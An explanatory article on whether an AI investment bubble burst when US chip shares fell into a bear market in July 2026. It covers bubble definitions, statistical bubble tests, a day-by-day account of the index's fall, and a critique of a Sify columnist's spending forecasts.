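# Did the AI bubble burst in July 2026? The competing verdicts and what markets did next

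## What it means to say a stock bubble has burst

In July 2026 the PHLX Semiconductor Index, which tracks the shares of US-listed chip companies, fell by about a fifth. Demand for artificial intelligence (AI) had driven those shares up, and commentators disagreed about what the fall meant. Llewellyn-Smith (2026) declared the AI bubble over in *Put a cork in the AI bubble. It’s done*, an article for the Australian site MacroBusiness. The Indian site Sify had argued earlier in the month that no burst was coming, and the Russian site 3DNews, relaying a Bloomberg report, called talk of a crash premature. They disagreed partly because it is unclear what counts as a bubble bursting. Share prices can collapse while companies keep spending, and a large fall in price doesn't necessarily mean there was ever a bubble.

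### How AI money reaches the chipmakers

The chain of payments begins with customers, who pay AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic for subscriptions or for the use of their models. Those companies need enormous amounts of computing power and rent much of it from the hyperscalers, the few firms (chiefly Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta) that buy the most AI data centres and also run AI in their own products. Hyperscalers and AI companies order new data centres, and the chips for them bring revenue to Nvidia, which designs AI processors, and to Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, which make memory chips. Nvidia now depends almost entirely on these orders. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, put its data-centre revenue at $75.2 billion out of $81.6 billion in a single quarter.

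But a hyperscaler pays for a data centre now and collects from AI customers over the following years, so somebody has to finance the gap. *AI Bubble* (Landoni and Wang, 2025, updated October 2026), an essay, puts the four hyperscalers' capital spending (money for long-lived assets, here mostly data centres and chips) at about $411 billion in 2025. The companies planned to spend between $720 billion and $745 billion in 2026. If those assets last ten years on average, they lose about $73 billion of their value each year. If the owners keep a quarter of each dollar of AI revenue after direct costs, they need $293 billion of revenue a year to cover that loss alone. Estimates that also include a return for investors range from $261 billion to $879 billion, depending on the assumed margin and return. These figures are rough because some of the spending is unrelated to AI.

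A share price can fall while the company's profits are still growing, because a share entitles its owner to a slice of future profits and its price moves when expectations change. Suppose a chipmaker earns $5 a share this year, and investors expect $10 next year and pay 20 times that, or $200. Then customers trim their plans and the forecast drops to $7. At 20 times the new forecast, the price falls 30% to $140, even though profit is still expected to grow by 40%. If investors also expect slower growth after that and pay only 15 times the forecast, the price drops to $105, nearly half below where it started, while orders are still rising.

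Chipmakers are unusually exposed to this because they sell the equipment for expansion. If data-centre spending jumps by 78% in one year, as the hyperscalers' plans for 2026 implied, and then stays at that level, chip orders stop growing. Michael O'Rourke, chief market strategist at the broker Jonestrading, similarly said in a report on The Wealth Advisor that big technology companies' growth forecasts need only level off for investors to decide that something is wrong. So rising AI spending does little to show that chip shares are fairly priced, and a fall in those shares is weak evidence that spending is about to drop.

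### Corrections, bear markets and crashes

A drawdown is the percentage by which a price stands below its recent peak. Investors call a drawdown of 10% a correction and one of 20% a bear market, but there is no agreed threshold for a crash. *Bubbles for Fama* (Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2018) sets it at 40%, and *What Is a Market Bubble?*, a guide for savers from the brokerage Schwab, cites the same figure. These terms describe only the fall in price. A recession or a rise in interest rates can cause a bear market in shares that were not overpriced.

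Two people can also describe the same share in opposite ways if they measure from different starting points. Suppose a share doubles from $100 to $200 and then falls 36%, to $128. Someone who bought at $100 is still 28% ahead, while someone who bought at $200 has lost more than a third. The share must rise 56% to get back to $200, because the $72 it lost is 56% of $128.

Chip shares did almost exactly this in 2026. *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (Ehsan, 2026) reported that the chip index closed on 30 November 35.5% below its record close of 14,634.72, set on 22 June, but still up 33% for the year. The thresholds below are calculated from that record close.

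| Name | Fall from the peak | Chip index at that point | Rise then needed to regain the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | 10% | 13,171 | 11% |
| Bear market | 20% | 11,708 | 25% |
| Crash, by the 40% rule of Greenwood and colleagues | 40% | 8,781 | 67% |

### What makes a rise a bubble

Calling something a bubble is a claim about its value, which is much harder to establish than a fall in its price. Economists usually split the price of a share into two parts, P = F + B. F is the fundamental value, the profits that investors can reasonably expect, discounted because the money comes later and may not come at all. B is the remainder. A bubble exists when B is above zero, meaning that buyers are paying part of the price only because they expect to sell for more later.

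B can persist even when investors know about it. If they want 10% a year for holding the share, B has to grow by 10% a year, and it makes sense for them to hold on as long as they expect that growth. When they stop expecting it, B has no profits behind it to slow its fall. Other theories, which Wang and Chen also review, put more emphasis on investors' mistakes. Buyers extrapolate from recent gains, pessimists find it costly or risky to bet against the share, and so the optimists set the price. Borrowing makes all of this worse, since people who bought with loans may have to sell when prices drop.

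Nobody can observe F. Whether the invented chipmaker's $200 price contained a bubble depends on whether $10 was a sensible forecast at the time, and the later fall to $140 does not show whether it was. New technology makes forecasting even harder. An August 2026 blog post from the ECB, the euro area's central bank, lists railways, electricity, radio and the internet as technologies that changed the world and went through a boom and bust.

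It also matters which part of the AI business is meant. In May 2026 Wang and Chen saw bubble-like pricing mainly in private AI companies, low-profit application firms and speculative data-centre projects, and thought the largest listed suppliers had real revenue. Llewellyn-Smith took almost the opposite view: "The bubble was always in the chips, not in the hyperscalers buying them."

### Fama's objection and a reply

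The economist Eugene Fama, a Nobel laureate known for his work on efficient markets, distrusts the idea of a bubble and calls the word "treacherous". He defines a bubble as an "irrational strong price increase that implies a predictable strong decline". By that definition, investors must be able to predict the decline, not just identify a bubble after the crash. If such bubbles existed, shares that had soared would, on average, do unusually badly afterwards, and Fama maintains that they do not. He also points out that any test of whether a price is too high also tests a formula for the right price, so a "too high" result may only mean that the formula is wrong.

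Central bankers have some sympathy with this view. *Bubble conditions in US equities and gold?* (2025), from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, found no reliable evidence that price falls after strong rises are predictable.

Greenwood and colleagues took up the challenge on Fama's terms. They searched US data from 1928 to 2012 for industries whose shares had returned at least 100% in two years, both outright and in excess of the market. They also required a return of at least 50% over five years, to exclude industries that were only recovering from a slump. They found 40 run-ups, 21 of which were followed by a crash, defined as a 40% drawdown within two years. The same method outside the United States produced 107 run-ups and 53 crashes.

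These results partly support Fama. The 40 industries gained an average of 7% in the year after the run-up. Over two years they gained nothing on average, about the same as the wider market. But the industries that crashed lost 42% over two years, while the others gained 46%. The chance of a crash was also far above normal. Advisor Perspectives (2017), reporting on the research before its final publication, put the chance at 14% in a randomly chosen two-year period since 1928, 53% after a run-up of 100% over the market, and 80% after one of 150%.

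Investors could not have profited quickly from knowing this. In the 21 crashes, prices peaked on average six months after the industry first met the rule, having risen another 30%. Computer hardware stocks met the rule in March 1999 and more than doubled again before falling 68%. Computer software stocks met it in 1978, 1992 and 1999, but crashed only after the last of these.

Some features of a run-up helped to tell the two groups apart. The industries that crashed tended to have rising volatility, heavy issues of new shares, young firms outperforming older ones, and prices that rose faster towards the end. Sales growth did not help in the American data, though it had some predictive power abroad. The American result weakens the argument that fast-growing chip revenue protects against a crash.

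The sample is small, and effectively smaller than 40 run-ups because four of them belong to the dot-com boom. The cut-offs are also a matter of choice. An industry that lost 20% a year for four years would not count as a crash, because it would be down only 36% after two years. Still, the study gives the best available starting odds. The chip index more than doubled between the end of 2025 and 22 June 2026, which is the kind of rise the rule covers. A fair forecast at the peak would have put the chance of a crash at about even, or higher if chip shares had beaten the market by much more than 100% over the full two years. Those odds did not support a confident forecast in either direction. The size of the July fall does not settle the question either. The chip index lost 20.6% that month, and in 17 of the 21 crashes the industry lost at least 20% in a single month, but that figure does not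 show how often such months occur without a crash.

### A test for explosive prices

Another line of research leaves profits aside and looks at the shape of the price path. Most of the time a share price behaves roughly like a random walk, in which tomorrow's price is today's plus a step that nobody can predict. In a bubble the rise feeds on itself. Statisticians capture the difference in one number, δ, in an equation that in its simplest form reads

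price this month = δ × price last month + an unpredictable step.

If the price is 100 and δ is 1, the best forecast for the next period is also 100. If δ is 1.05, the forecasts for the next three periods are 105, 110.25 and 115.76. Economists call a path like this, where each step is larger than the one before, explosive.

Phillips, Shi and Yu (2015), in *Testing for multiple bubbles*, built the best-known test on this, usually called PSY after their initials. A single estimate over several decades would dilute a short-lived bubble, so the test estimates δ over many stretches of the price record, with different lengths and starting dates, and keeps the strongest evidence that δ is above 1. It then compares that result with what simulated random walks produce by chance. If the result for the real price is stronger than, say, 95% of the simulated ones, the price counts as explosive. A similar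 month-by-month comparison dates the start and end of the episode. The test identified the famous booms and collapses in the long history of the S&P 500, the main index of large US companies. Phillips and colleagues see such tests as an early warning for central banks and regulators.

Three recent papers apply PSY or a close relative to AI shares, with conflicting results. Basele, Phillips and Shi (2025), in *Speculative bubbles in the recent AI boom*, found bubbles between December 2022 and January 2025 in the technology-heavy Nasdaq index and in every "Magnificent Seven" company (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla) except Apple. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection*, ran PSY on a much longer Nasdaq record, from 1975 to 2025, and found no explosive episode in the AI years. They did find explosive behavior in four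 of the seven companies when tested individually, most clearly in Nvidia.

Sarkar and Wells (2026) used a related test in *Is There an AI Bubble?* that allows for periods of unusual turbulence, which older methods can mistake for bubbles. They too found no sign of a bubble in the Nasdaq. But Nvidia was explosive from November 2023 to September 2024, and the contract chipmaker TSMC and the memory maker Micron became explosive in the autumn of 2025 and were still explosive when the data ended. This partly supports Llewellyn-Smith's view that the bubble was in the chips, though Alphabet, a hyperscaler, was also explosive from October 2025.

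A positive PSY result doesn't necessarily mean that speculation is driving prices. Chen and colleagues simulated a market without speculation, in which a new technology raises profits for some years and then matures. PSY reported a bubble in 93% to 100% of the simulations, depending on the price measure. The researchers then removed from real share prices the part that company revenue and research spending could explain. The bubble signal disappeared for Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet, but not for Tesla. They made a similar correction for the Nasdaq as a whole, using technology investment, productivity and patents, and found no explosive price growth in the AI years. They acknowledge that this correction may also remove part of a bubble, because a boom in share prices can itself encourage investment in technology. Their data end in December 2025, before chip shares doubled.

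End dates also need care. Sarkar and Wells date the "collapse" of Nvidia's bubble to September 2024, when the share price stopped accelerating, but they also report that it climbed to about $147 that November.

### Four questions in one

In March 2026, before the chip index peaked, Fortune (2026) published a claim that an AI bubble had already burst, along with a warning that AI profits might fall next. The question "Has the bubble burst?" can mean at least four things, and the answers may differ on any given day.

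1. **Have chip shares fallen far enough?** A 20% fall is enough for a bear market, and the stricter rule for a crash asks for 40%.
2. **Have they stayed down?** Nobody can answer this in the month of the fall. A two-year window that opened in June 2026 would run until June 2028.
3. **Has spending on AI fallen?** This is about orders for data centres and payments from customers. Landoni and Wang treat overpriced shares and excessive investment as separate claims, each of which needs its own evidence.
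4. **Has the damage reached the wider market or the economy?** In the 21 American crashes that Greenwood and colleagues studied, the whole stock market lost 13% on average over the two years after the run-up. Debt is one way for trouble to spread, and by October 2026 companies had issued about $466 billion of AI-related debt that year, against $101 billion in 2025, according to Financial Times figures that Landoni and Wang cite.

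## January to 17 July 2026: chip shares double, then enter a bear market

The chip index rose 107%, from 7,083.13 at the end of 2025 to a record close of 14,634.72 on 22 June 2026. Almost all of the rise came after March, as the index gained only about 7% in the first three months of the year. On 23 April it passed 10,000 during a record run of 17 daily gains, according to a headline carried with 每日经济新闻's Chinese market bulletin, *费城半导体指数涨3%，报12024.67点* (2026). It rose 87.8% in the second quarter, which Axios' *Semiconductor stocks just had their best quarter ever* (2026) ranked as the best quarter since records began in 1994, a period that includes the dot-com boom.

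The broader market lagged far behind chip shares. In the first half of the year, the S&P 500 returned 9% and the Magnificent Seven, which include all four hyperscalers, lost 1%, according to the fund manager Vanguard. Investors were therefore paying twice as much for the companies that sell AI equipment and slightly less for a group that includes the largest buyers of that equipment. This fits Llewellyn-Smith's view that the bubble was in chips, but it also fits a more ordinary explanation, that the hyperscalers' spending was becoming profit for their suppliers.

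### A shortage of memory

Nvidia's shares rose much less than many other chip shares in this rally. They gained 14.7% in the second quarter, while Intel's gained 216.4% and those of AMD, which also makes AI processors, gained more than 185%. Shares in Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research, which make machines for chip factories, more than doubled. Memory makers gained the most over the year to date. On 17 July, after weeks of falls, Sandisk was still up 506% and Micron 209%, compared with 10% for Nvidia, according to ABC News' *What to know about the AI chip stock selloff* (2026).

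Memory-chip makers appealed to investors because their profits can rise much faster than their prices. AI data centres need a great deal of memory, and new factories are slow and expensive to build. When orders jump, output can't keep up, so the price rises, and most of the increase goes to profit. Suppose a chip costs $8 to make and sells for $10. If the price doubles to $20 and the cost doesn't change, the profit on each chip goes from $2 to $12. Profits also fall faster than prices. If the price then drops 25%, from $20 to $15, the profit drops 42%, from $12 to $7.

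Micron earned $1.91 a share in the quarter that ended in May 2025 and $25.11 a year later, about 13 times as much. Its share price rose to about nine times its old level over twelve months. Investors were therefore paying less for each dollar of current profit than a year before, which suggests they weren't ignoring earnings. But that doesn't show the price was reasonable, because if the $25.11 depended on a shortage, the shares were cheap only if the shortage lasted. Steve Sosnick, chief market analyst at Interactive Brokers, asked in Reuters' *U.S. chip stocks hit rocky patch* (2026), "how long can we expect this to continue".

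Many analysts expected the boom to continue for some time. BofA Securities forecast in a July note that worldwide capital spending on cloud and AI infrastructure would approach $1.5 trillion by 2027, growing by 40% to 50% in a year. Analysts' price targets for Micron were more than 60% above its share price, and those for Nvidia were more than 40% above. Some other large chip companies already traded at about their targets.

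Momentum trading also played a part. Momentum traders buy shares because they have been rising, which pushes the price up further and attracts more buyers. Funds that track US chip shares took in about $12 billion in the two weeks to 17 June. In the following week, which included the record close, investors pulled out about $11 billion, the largest weekly outflow this century. Flows that reverse within a month probably don't reflect a long-term forecast of demand for memory.

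### Warnings around the peak

By 7 May, several Wall Street veterans thought chip shares had risen much too far, according to a headline from that day that appears with *费城半导体指数跌幅收窄至不足2%* (2026), from the Chinese business outlet Yicai (第一财经). The headline also compared the strength of the chip index with the eve of the dot-com crash.

The first serious fall came on 5 June. Nasdaq's *PHLX Semiconductor 2.0x Daily Leveraged*, an index built to move twice as much each day as the chip index, lost 20.5%, so the chip index must have lost about 10%. *Semiconductor stocks just had their worst week since 2020* (Amir, 2026) appeared on 13 June, but the ranking in its title is doubtful. *美股收盘* (财联社, 2026), a report from the Chinese news agency Cailian Press, described a 10% drop in the week to 17 July as the largest since April 2025. If a June week had been the worst since 2020, it would have been worse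 than April 2025 too, and the July drop would have been the largest only since June.

The Swiss bank UBS advised clients in mid-June to cut their technology holdings. Anyone who sold at once missed the last part of the rise. Shares in the memory and storage makers Micron, Western Digital, Sandisk and Seagate set records on 15 June, according to another Yicai headline, listed with 第一财经's *费城半导体指数大跌5%* (2026). The Investing.com page *Philadelphia Semiconductor Index* shows that the chip index rose 6.42% in the last session before 22 June. The index peaked on the 22nd after gaining another 2%.

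Four days later, on Friday 26 June, it lost 737.30 points, or 5.29%, and ended almost 10% below the record. Micron dropped 6.7% that day, after jumping more than 15% the day before on its results, according to *美股半导体板块遭重创！费城指数暴跌5.29%，安森美狂泻23.66%，AI大顶？* (2026), from the Chinese finance site 金融界. *美股四大指數收黑！費城半導體狂瀉737點* (2026), from the Taiwanese broadcaster SET News (三立新聞網), tied the fall to reports that OpenAI might delay its share listing until 2027. The link is plausible, because a listing would have given OpenAI cash to spend on computing power. But ON Semiconductor also fell 23.66% that day after agreeing to buy another chip company for about $7 billion in shares, which had little to do with OpenAI.

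The index recovered most of the loss in two sessions and closed June at about 14,270. By then the run-up had some of the features that Greenwood and colleagues found were more common in run-ups that ended in crashes. Volatility had surged, as Axios noted, and prices had risen far faster in the second quarter than in the first. A large issue of new shares followed on 10 July, when SK Hynix began trading in the United States after selling $26.5 billion of stock.

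### Out of chips and into software

The chip index fell 6.3% on Wednesday 1 July and 5.4% on Thursday 2 July, a combined loss of 11.4%. *AI chip stocks lost 12% in two days* (Constantin, 2026), an article for The Next Web, gives a higher figure because it adds the two percentages, even though the second fall started from a lower level. The two falls left the index at about 12,650, nearly 14% below its record and well into a correction. Micron lost more than 10% on the Wednesday alone.

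That Thursday the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, closed at a record of about 52,900. Constantin attributed the contrast to a rotation, with investors selling shares in companies that build AI infrastructure and buying shares in business-software companies that sell AI products.

In a rotation, investors change which shares they own without leaving the stock market. If a pension fund sells $100 million of Micron shares and buys shares in a software company with the money, it pushes Micron's price down and the software company's price up, but it still has the same amount invested in shares. This switch makes sense for an investor who expects AI to be profitable but thinks the profits will go to different companies. Chipmakers earn most while computing power is scarce. A software company usually has to rent computing power, so it benefits when that gets cheaper,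 provided customers are willing to pay for its AI features.

A rotation therefore differs from a general loss of faith in AI, though it costs owners of chip shares just as much. The Dow's record is only modest evidence that a rotation took place. Apple did much to lift the Dow that day, gaining 5% after Bloomberg reported its production plans for a folding iPhone. A weak jobs report had also made a rise in interest rates less likely, which tends to help shares of all kinds.

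### TSMC's good results

Chip shares steadied in the following week. Reuters reported on Monday 13 July that the index was a little over 11% below its record and still up 83% for the year. The next test was the results of the contract chipmaker TSMC, which investors treat as a guide to demand across the industry.

TSMC reported on Thursday 16 July that its quarterly profit had risen 77% from a year earlier, more than analysts had forecast. But its US-listed shares fell 2.3%, and chip shares in the S&P 500 fell 4.3%, according to The Straits Times' *Wall Street ends lower as chip weakness offsets solid earnings, economic data* (2026), a Reuters report. Sandisk lost 12.6% and Western Digital 9.2%. Nearly three out of four companies in the S&P 500 rose that day, according to AsiaOne's *Slumping AI stocks drag down markets around the world* (2026), an Associated Press report, but the index slipped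 0.5% because large companies count for more in it. Paul Nolte, a strategist at the wealth manager Murphy & Sylvest, said the rest of the market was "doing fine" and that chips had grown from 8% of the index to over 20% in three or four years.

Chip share prices already reflected high expectations. Even after its fall, the sector was up nearly 70% for the year. Analysts expected second-quarter profits at chip and chip-equipment companies to be 131% higher than a year earlier, according to 第一财经's *费城半导体指数跌入熊市，日本股王一个月腰斩* (2026), another Yicai report. A 77% rise therefore gave investors little reason to pay more.

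TSMC also raised its planned capital spending for 2026 from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion. *美股“AI信仰”遭遇严峻考验* (2026), from the Chinese finance site 金融界, reported that this revived doubts about whether AI spending could last. TSMC presumably expects more orders if it is adding about 15% to its budget, but new factories also end shortages, and the company will have to pay for them even if its customers later cut back.

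### What else analysts blamed

Several analysts blamed investors rather than the companies for the fall. Many holders had huge gains to protect, and some had borrowed to buy. Stephen Innes, an independent analyst quoted by Yicai, argued that once good news stops lifting a share, what matters is how many owners are waiting to take their profits. 吳 (2026) reported from Taipei in *AI投資熱潮降溫致半導體股陷熊市 紐約股市全面下跌* that Kim Sung-no of BNK Securities in South Korea likewise saw investors cutting oversized chip holdings back to normal. Indebted small investors in South Korea were already being forced to sell.

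This explanation has some merit, since it fits the June fund flows and shows why some of the year's biggest winners fell hardest on 16 July. But crowded holdings don't prove that the shares were worth their earlier price. A bubble would also leave many investors with large gains and borrowed money, and profit-taking doesn't explain why they sold in July.

Interest rates are a weaker explanation. ABC News reported that futures prices on 17 July implied a 52% chance of an American rate rise in September, which would make borrowing for data centres more expensive. Lorie Logan, president of the Dallas Federal Reserve, had called for "modestly" higher rates on 16 July. But most shares rose that day, when worries about rates should have hurt them. The two-day fall at the start of the month also came as a rate rise was becoming less likely.

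News about AI models also unsettled investors. Alphabet's shares fell nearly 4.5% on 16 July after reports that it had delayed its Gemini 3.5 Pro model, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close lower as chip stocks sink on AI spending concerns* (2026). The next day the Chinese company Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, an open model that reportedly rivalled the leading American ones. If customers can get a similar model elsewhere, American companies may struggle to charge enough to recover their spending on data centres. That worry may have added to Friday's losses, but it can't explain Thursday's much larger fall in chip shares, which came before the unveiling.

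None of these explanations was based on a reported drop in chip orders. ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, had also beaten forecasts that week, but its shares fell too. Investors were worried about demand in later years. The Associated Press described a fear that companies would buy less memory and fewer processors if AI produced less profit and productivity than its promoters had promised.

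### Across the 20% line

On Friday 17 July the chip index fell more than 5% soon after the opening, and AMD was at one point down more than 7%. The index recovered most of that loss and closed 1.6% lower at about 11,670. That was just over 20% below its record, enough for a bear market, as Xinhua's *U.S. stocks slide as semiconductors slip into technical bear market* (2026) reported. Some outlets had announced the bear market on Thursday, when the index closed about 19% below the record.

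Except for the year-end figure and the record, the levels in the table are calculated from percentage changes in press reports. For example, the 30 June close is calculated from the index's 18.2% loss in July up to the 17th, a figure from *費半入熊市！19檔科技7月遭血洗跌逾25% Sandisk、美光最慘* (2026) on the Taiwanese finance site 鉅亨網.

| Close on | Chip index | Below the record |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2025 | 7,083.13 | – |
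| 31 March 2026 | about 7,600 | – |
| 22 June | 14,634.72 | record |
| 26 June | about 13,200 | 9.8% |
| 30 June | about 14,270 | 2.5% |
| 2 July | about 12,650 | 13.6% |
| 10 July | about 12,960 | 11.4% |
| 16 July | about 11,870 | 18.9% |
| 17 July | about 11,670 | 20.2% |

The wider market fell much less. The S&P 500 closed on 17 July at 7,457.69, down 1.6% for the week, and the Nasdaq at 25,520.24, down 2.9%, while the chip index lost 10%. "It's like the market has chip fatigue," Ryan Detrick, chief market strategist at the investment firm Carson Group, said in CNA's *Wall St ends lower for the day and week* (2026). He attributed the worry to shares that had risen too fast and were returning to more reasonable levels.

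The index had fallen only about 35 points below the bear-market threshold, which chip shares cross fairly often. According to Dow Jones data in the Yicai report, the chip index fell more than 20% six times in ten years, while the S&P 500 did so twice. The chip index had recovered from all the earlier falls, since it set a record in June. Kevin Gordon of the Schwab Center for Financial Research told Yicai that the latest fall was not an especially dangerous warning. Given that history, a 20% drop was weak evidence that a bubble had burst. Minutes after trading resumed on Monday 20 July, the index was up 3% at 12,024.67, back above the threshold.

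## 6 July: Sify's argument that the bubble refuses to burst

On Monday 6 July, Bordoloi (2026) argued in *$725 Billion Down, Trillions To Go* that the AI bubble was refusing to burst. Satyen K. Bordoloi is a journalist and scriptwriter in Mumbai who writes regularly for Sify. Chip shares were already in a correction, but the bear market began eleven days later and South Korean chip shares collapsed three weeks later. Bordoloi was making a forecast, not replying to Llewellyn-Smith, since MacroBusiness did not declare the bubble finished until the end of the month. He described chipmakers such as Nvidia as flying high and did not mention the chip index's 11.4% fall the week before.

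Bordoloi notes that critics have predicted a burst every year since 2023, while spending on AI kept rising. He argues that the money buys physical equipment that will stay useful, and that large research firms expect the spending to continue. He also says that infrastructure booms take 10 to 15 years to play out, and that shortages of computing power and electricity will prolong this one. He therefore expects the build-out to last perhaps another decade. This forecast is about spending rather than share prices, and Bordoloi also wrote that "a massive correction of overvalued stocks is most likely in the works".

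Sify's owner, Sify Technologies, runs data centres in India and benefits when companies want more of them. Bordoloi doesn't mention that business, although he ends with a passage on India's shortage of data centres, which he calls a possible opportunity of the decade. This commercial interest is a good reason to check his figures, though it doesn't make him wrong.

### The $725 billion

The headline figure of $725 billion is the amount that the four hyperscalers planned to spend in 2026. Bordoloi lists $200 billion for Amazon, $175–185 billion for Alphabet, about $190 billion for Microsoft and $145 billion for Meta, which add up to $710–720 billion. The difference comes from Alphabet, which had raised its plan to $180–190 billion in April, according to Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), a running count of the four companies' spending. With $190 billion for Alphabet, the total is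 $725 billion.

That is also the most the companies expected to spend. Bloomberg's *US Big Tech ratchets up AI spending to $725b this year* (2026) reported "as much as $725 billion", and the bottom of the range was $695 billion.

Bordoloi opens by saying that AI investment is doubling every year. The table compares his yearly totals with the four companies' capital spending. The spending figures for 2023 and 2024 come from Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2025).

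| Year | Bordoloi's total | The four companies' capital spending | Rise on the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | about $150 billion | $155 billion | – |
| 2024 | over $250 billion | $251 billion | 62% |
| 2025 | about $580 billion | $416 billion | 66% |
| 2026 | $700–900 billion | $695–725 billion (April plans) | 67–74% |

His figure for 2025 is far too high for these four companies. It matches an International Energy Agency (IEA) forecast for worldwide investment in data centres, which Fortune (2025) reported, so he probably put a global figure into a series about four companies. The mistake weakens his own argument, because a rise from $580 billion to $725 billion would be only 25%, a sharp slowdown. The companies' actual spending was growing by about two-thirds a year, and that growth rate was rising slightly. The research group Epoch AI found much the same for these four companies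 and Oracle, whose combined spending grew 72% a year from mid-2023 to the end of 2025, doubling about every 15 months.

Some of the spending growth in 2026 came from higher prices. Microsoft attributed about $25 billion of its $190 billion to higher component prices. Without that, its spending would rise 40% over 2025 instead of 61%. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told analysts that most of Meta's latest increase came from component costs, particularly memory. The price rise that had multiplied Micron's profits also accounted for part of the hyperscalers' extra spending, which therefore bought less new computing power than the totals suggest. If memory became cheaper, total spending could fall without anyone cancelling a data centre.

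### Forecasts in the trillions

To show that the boom will last, Bordoloi cites a Goldman Sachs projection that the four companies will spend $5.3 trillion between 2025 and 2030. *Private infra, real estate capital to play larger financing role* (Shah, 2026), a Reuters report of 3 June, confirms the figure for the same companies and adds that Goldman had forecast $4.5 trillion a few weeks earlier, before first-quarter results. An increase of $800 billion in one earnings season suggests that the analysts were largely following the companies' own plans, so their projection is weak independent support for those plans.

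The projection appeared in research about a financing problem. Goldman Sachs' *Private Markets Are Expected to Have a Growing Role* (2026) explains that the hyperscalers may need so much money that bond investors reach the limit of what they will lend to a handful of companies. Amanda Lynam, the bank's chief credit strategist, also warned that estimates of hyperscaler spending were growing much faster than the construction of data centres. Bordoloi left these warnings out.

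Goldman's $5.3 trillion forecast implies that spending growth will slow. The companies spent about $416 billion in 2025 and planned up to $725 billion for 2026, which leaves roughly $4.2 trillion for the four years after that. To reach that total, spending would need to grow by about 15% a year, compared with around 70% in 2026. These figures are approximate because Goldman counts in fiscal years. Chipmakers' shares depend heavily on how fast orders grow, so they could crash even if Goldman's forecast comes true.

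Bordoloi adds, without naming a source, that spending by all companies will pass $7 trillion over the same period. The figure may come from *Tracking Trillions*, in which Lee and Greenbaum (2026), of Goldman's research institute, arrive at $7.6 trillion for 2026 to 2031. They start with Wall Street's estimates of Nvidia's future sales, then add the buildings and power stations that so many chips would need. They call the result a scenario, not a forecast, and do not estimate customer demand for AI, so using their total as evidence of that demand assumes what is in dispute.

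He also relies on the market researcher IDC, the consultancy McKinsey and the investment firm Brookfield, and trusts them because their clients punish wrong guesses. Brookfield followed its forecast of $7 trillion over ten years with a $100 billion AI infrastructure fund. Bordoloi takes the fund as proof that Brookfield believes its numbers, but the fund also gives Brookfield a reason to want other investors to believe them.

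### Why he rejects the dot-com comparison

According to Bordoloi, the investors of 1999 paid for ideas that could never have made money. Pets.com spent more on shipping dog food than it earned from selling it, and Webvan set up same-day grocery delivery before it had the customers or the technology. Little was left when such companies failed. He argues that AI money goes into "steel, silicon and concrete" instead, and that a data centre still earns rent after its owner's shares have fallen. He distinguishes a correction from a collapse by whether the underlying asset keeps its value.

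But the dot-com years also saw an infrastructure boom, in which telecoms companies spent more than $100 billion on fibre-optic cable across the United States, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Big tech spending on AI data centers and infrastructure* (2025). They built far too much, and telecoms became the hardest-hit sector of the bust, with WorldCom and Global Crossing among the failures. Bordoloi names the surviving cables as a foundation of today's internet, but their survival did little to help the people who had paid for them. If a company spends $10 billion on a data centre and expects rent of $2 billion a year after costs, a glut that halves the rent means it takes ten years instead of five to recover the money, without any interest, even if all the machines still work.

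AI chips may not last ten years. Lee and Greenbaum give them a useful life of four to six years, compared with about 20 for the buildings and 25 or more for power equipment. The argument from durable assets is therefore much weaker for chips, which make up a large share of the cost. They note that rents for older Nvidia chips were still high enough to suggest lives of five or six years or longer, though this may only reflect the current shortage of computing power.

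That shortage is Bordoloi's best evidence for a long boom because it reflects customer demand rather than spending plans. He writes that the hyperscalers are rationing capacity and that parts of the industry have waiting lists of six to nine months. However, waiting lists show only that demand exceeds supply today, and every large company is now adding supply. Buyers who fear a shortage also tend to order early and order more than they need. Lee and Greenbaum see this "buy out the store before the storm" behaviour in parts of the AI supply chain.

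Bordoloi expects slow grid connections and regulation to stretch the boom over many years. Lee and Greenbaum agree that delays would usually just postpone construction. But they argue that if enough projects stalled at once, investors might doubt that revenue would arrive in time, and companies might then cut their plans.

### Companies that fund one another

In 2025 critics increasingly complained that AI companies were paying each other. Microsoft invests in OpenAI, which buys computing power from Microsoft, and Google and Anthropic have a similar arrangement. In July Bordoloi mentioned this charge and answered only that investment had kept growing. He had replied more fully two months earlier in *$725 Billion Investment, Best Tech Q1 Ever Says AI Bubble Isn't Bursting* (Bordoloi, 2026), where he imagines three people who each owe the next one ₹100. A single banknote goes round the circle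 and clears all three debts. Nobody is richer, but in his view trust has moved between them. He argues that, likewise, when AI companies invest in each other, the people who know the technology best are betting on it.

The analogy misses the critics' worry that the circulating money counts as revenue. Suppose Microsoft invests $10 billion in OpenAI and OpenAI spends all of it on Microsoft's computers. Microsoft reports $10 billion of extra sales, and investors may value its shares accordingly, although no outside customer has paid anything.

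Suppliers and customers also trusted each other in the telecoms boom. The venture investor Tunguz lists equipment makers' commitments to lend to their customers, including $8.1 billion from Lucent, $3.1 billion from Nortel and $2.4 billion from Cisco. Lucent's commitment equalled about a fifth of its record 1999 revenue. When the boom ended, Lucent's customers stopped buying, and its sales never recovered.

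Bordoloi's other answer in May is much stronger. Google Cloud's revenue grew by 63% in a year, which he attributes to banks, hospitals, manufacturers and governments. Meta's 33% growth came from advertisers, who are outside the circle. If he is right about Google's customers, most of the money comes from outside. But he gives no breakdown, and Anthropic is a large user of Google Cloud.

### From "never" to a massive correction

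Bordoloi (2025) had taken a much bolder line in his column of 6 October 2025, *Why the Alleged, Upcoming AI Crash Is Never Going To Happen*. He wrote that people waiting for the crash would "have to wait out their lives before it comes". He thought AI spending was mostly an upgrade of ordinary computing equipment under a new name, and could imagine a burst only if humanity gave up its phones and computers. He ruled out a near-total collapse like that of 2000, but conceded that some correction in AI shares was due and that many AI companies would disappear.

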